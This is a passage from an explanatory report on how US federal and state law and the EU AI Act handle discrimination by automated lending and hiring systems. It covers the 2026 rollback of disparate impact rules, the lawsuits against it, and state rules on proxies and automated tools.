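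The change in lending went further because it altered a regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and Regulation B sets out how they must comply. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and prohibited some lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act against lenders that are not banks, ended its own disparate impact enforcement (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

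Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a college or postcode to exclude Black applicants, but not, in the bureau's view, if its model has the same result unintentionally. The rule therefore gives a lender making ordinary personal loans no federal reason to search for a fairer model, as Upstart's monitor did. Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under a separate housing law in 2015.

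On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second such case. One issue is whether the credit act allows disparate impact claims, which the Supreme Court has never decided. The bureau argues that it does not, because the act lacks the language about effects that Congress used in other laws.

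### Balancing groups and proving intent

The government's main objection to disparate impact liability is that it pushes firms to balance groups. A company that fears a lawsuit whenever its rates differ between groups may adjust its decisions until the rates match, which means treating people differently by race. The Supreme Court similarly warned in its 2015 housing ruling that careless use of the doctrine could lead to numerical quotas. Upstart, for example, responded to criticism with a measure based on race, an adjustment for minority-serving colleges.

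The balancing argument is weaker against the legal test than against the way a cautious company might respond to it. Showing a disparity is only the first of the test's three steps, and an employer can still defend the requirement that caused it. The argument is stronger against Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish an impact ratio but gives them no occasion to justify it.

Defenders of disparate impact answer that intent is nearly impossible to prove against a model. A model has no motive, its developers may never have looked at race, and an applicant can't see its other decisions. In Mobley's case, for example, the same allegations supported a claim of disparate impact but not one of intentional discrimination. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the October lawsuit, said that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised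 ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products".

If software reads applicants' names, an audit that changes only the name can directly show different treatment, although a court would still have to decide whose intent that treatment reflects. Disparate impact claims require evidence that applicants rarely have, such as the ages missing in Mobley's case. But without disparate impact doctrine, federal law would generally offer no remedy for an unjustified, unintended disparity that arises through schools or past records.

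### State rules on proxies and automated tools

Some states have moved in the other direction. Massachusetts reached its settlement with the student lender Earnest three months after the executive order, and other states have written rules specifically for automated hiring.

| State | In force since | Main rule for employers | Role of bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems, including through proxies; four years of records | Relevant evidence in a discrimination case |
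| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect; no zip codes as proxies; notice to workers and applicants | No set method |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2026 | Use of an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | The state's commission may consider it |

The Illinois amendments require notice and ban uses of AI that have discriminatory effects (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Unusually, they also name a specific proxy, barring employers from using zip codes (American postcodes) to stand in for a protected group. The ban on discriminatory effects is likely to matter more, because other variables can replace a deleted proxy, as in the two-school example, and the ban applies whichever variable produces the disparity.

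California's rules define a proxy more broadly, as any characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. That could cover attendance at a women's or historically Black college, though the rules set no threshold for the correlation. The rules also define an employer's agent to include someone who uses an automated system to screen applicants for the employer, much as Judge Lin read federal law. After her June 2026 ruling, companies that run their tools from California may face state-law claims from applicants across the country.

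Connecticut's law covers tools whose output is a substantial factor in a decision, according to Mills. Under the law, an employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying that software made the choice. Employers were already responsible for their selection methods under Title VII, so the provision probably rules out a defense more than it creates a new duty. From October 2027, employers must also disclose a tool's purpose and the categories of data it uses.

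In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious law, which would have required employers that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it to the end of June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Mills gives reasonable care as Colorado's standard but does not distinguish the two acts, so employers cannot assume from this that the old duty survived unchanged.

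*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, alleges that the hiring software company Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranked them by their likelihood of success. The suit relies on consumer reporting law, which lets people see and correct their credit files, rather than on discrimination law. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove any disparity between groups. If they win, applicants could gain access to information they would need for a discrimination claim.

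### Hiring and credit under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before anyone has shown harm. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, along with software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must:

- assess and reduce its risks, including risks to fundamental rights
- examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them
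- document how the system works and have it keep logs
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively
- check that it meets the requirements before selling it

Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs, tell applicants that they are using it and assign competent people to oversee it. Lenders must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. A person who receives a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

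The act sets no maximum disparity and does not require any of the fairness metrics that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute. A provider could test for equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration, and justify its choice in the documentation. For most hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out the conformity check itself. Like Local Law 144, the act relies on the company's own account, but regulators can demand the documents and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

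These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems put on the market before then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to release products early.

Even under the AI Act, a rejected applicant in Europe depends mainly on equality law. Under the Race Equality Directive, if the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer or lender must prove that it did not discriminate. The logs and explanations required by the AI Act could provide those facts, but the act gives applicants no general right to see how the system treated everyone else.
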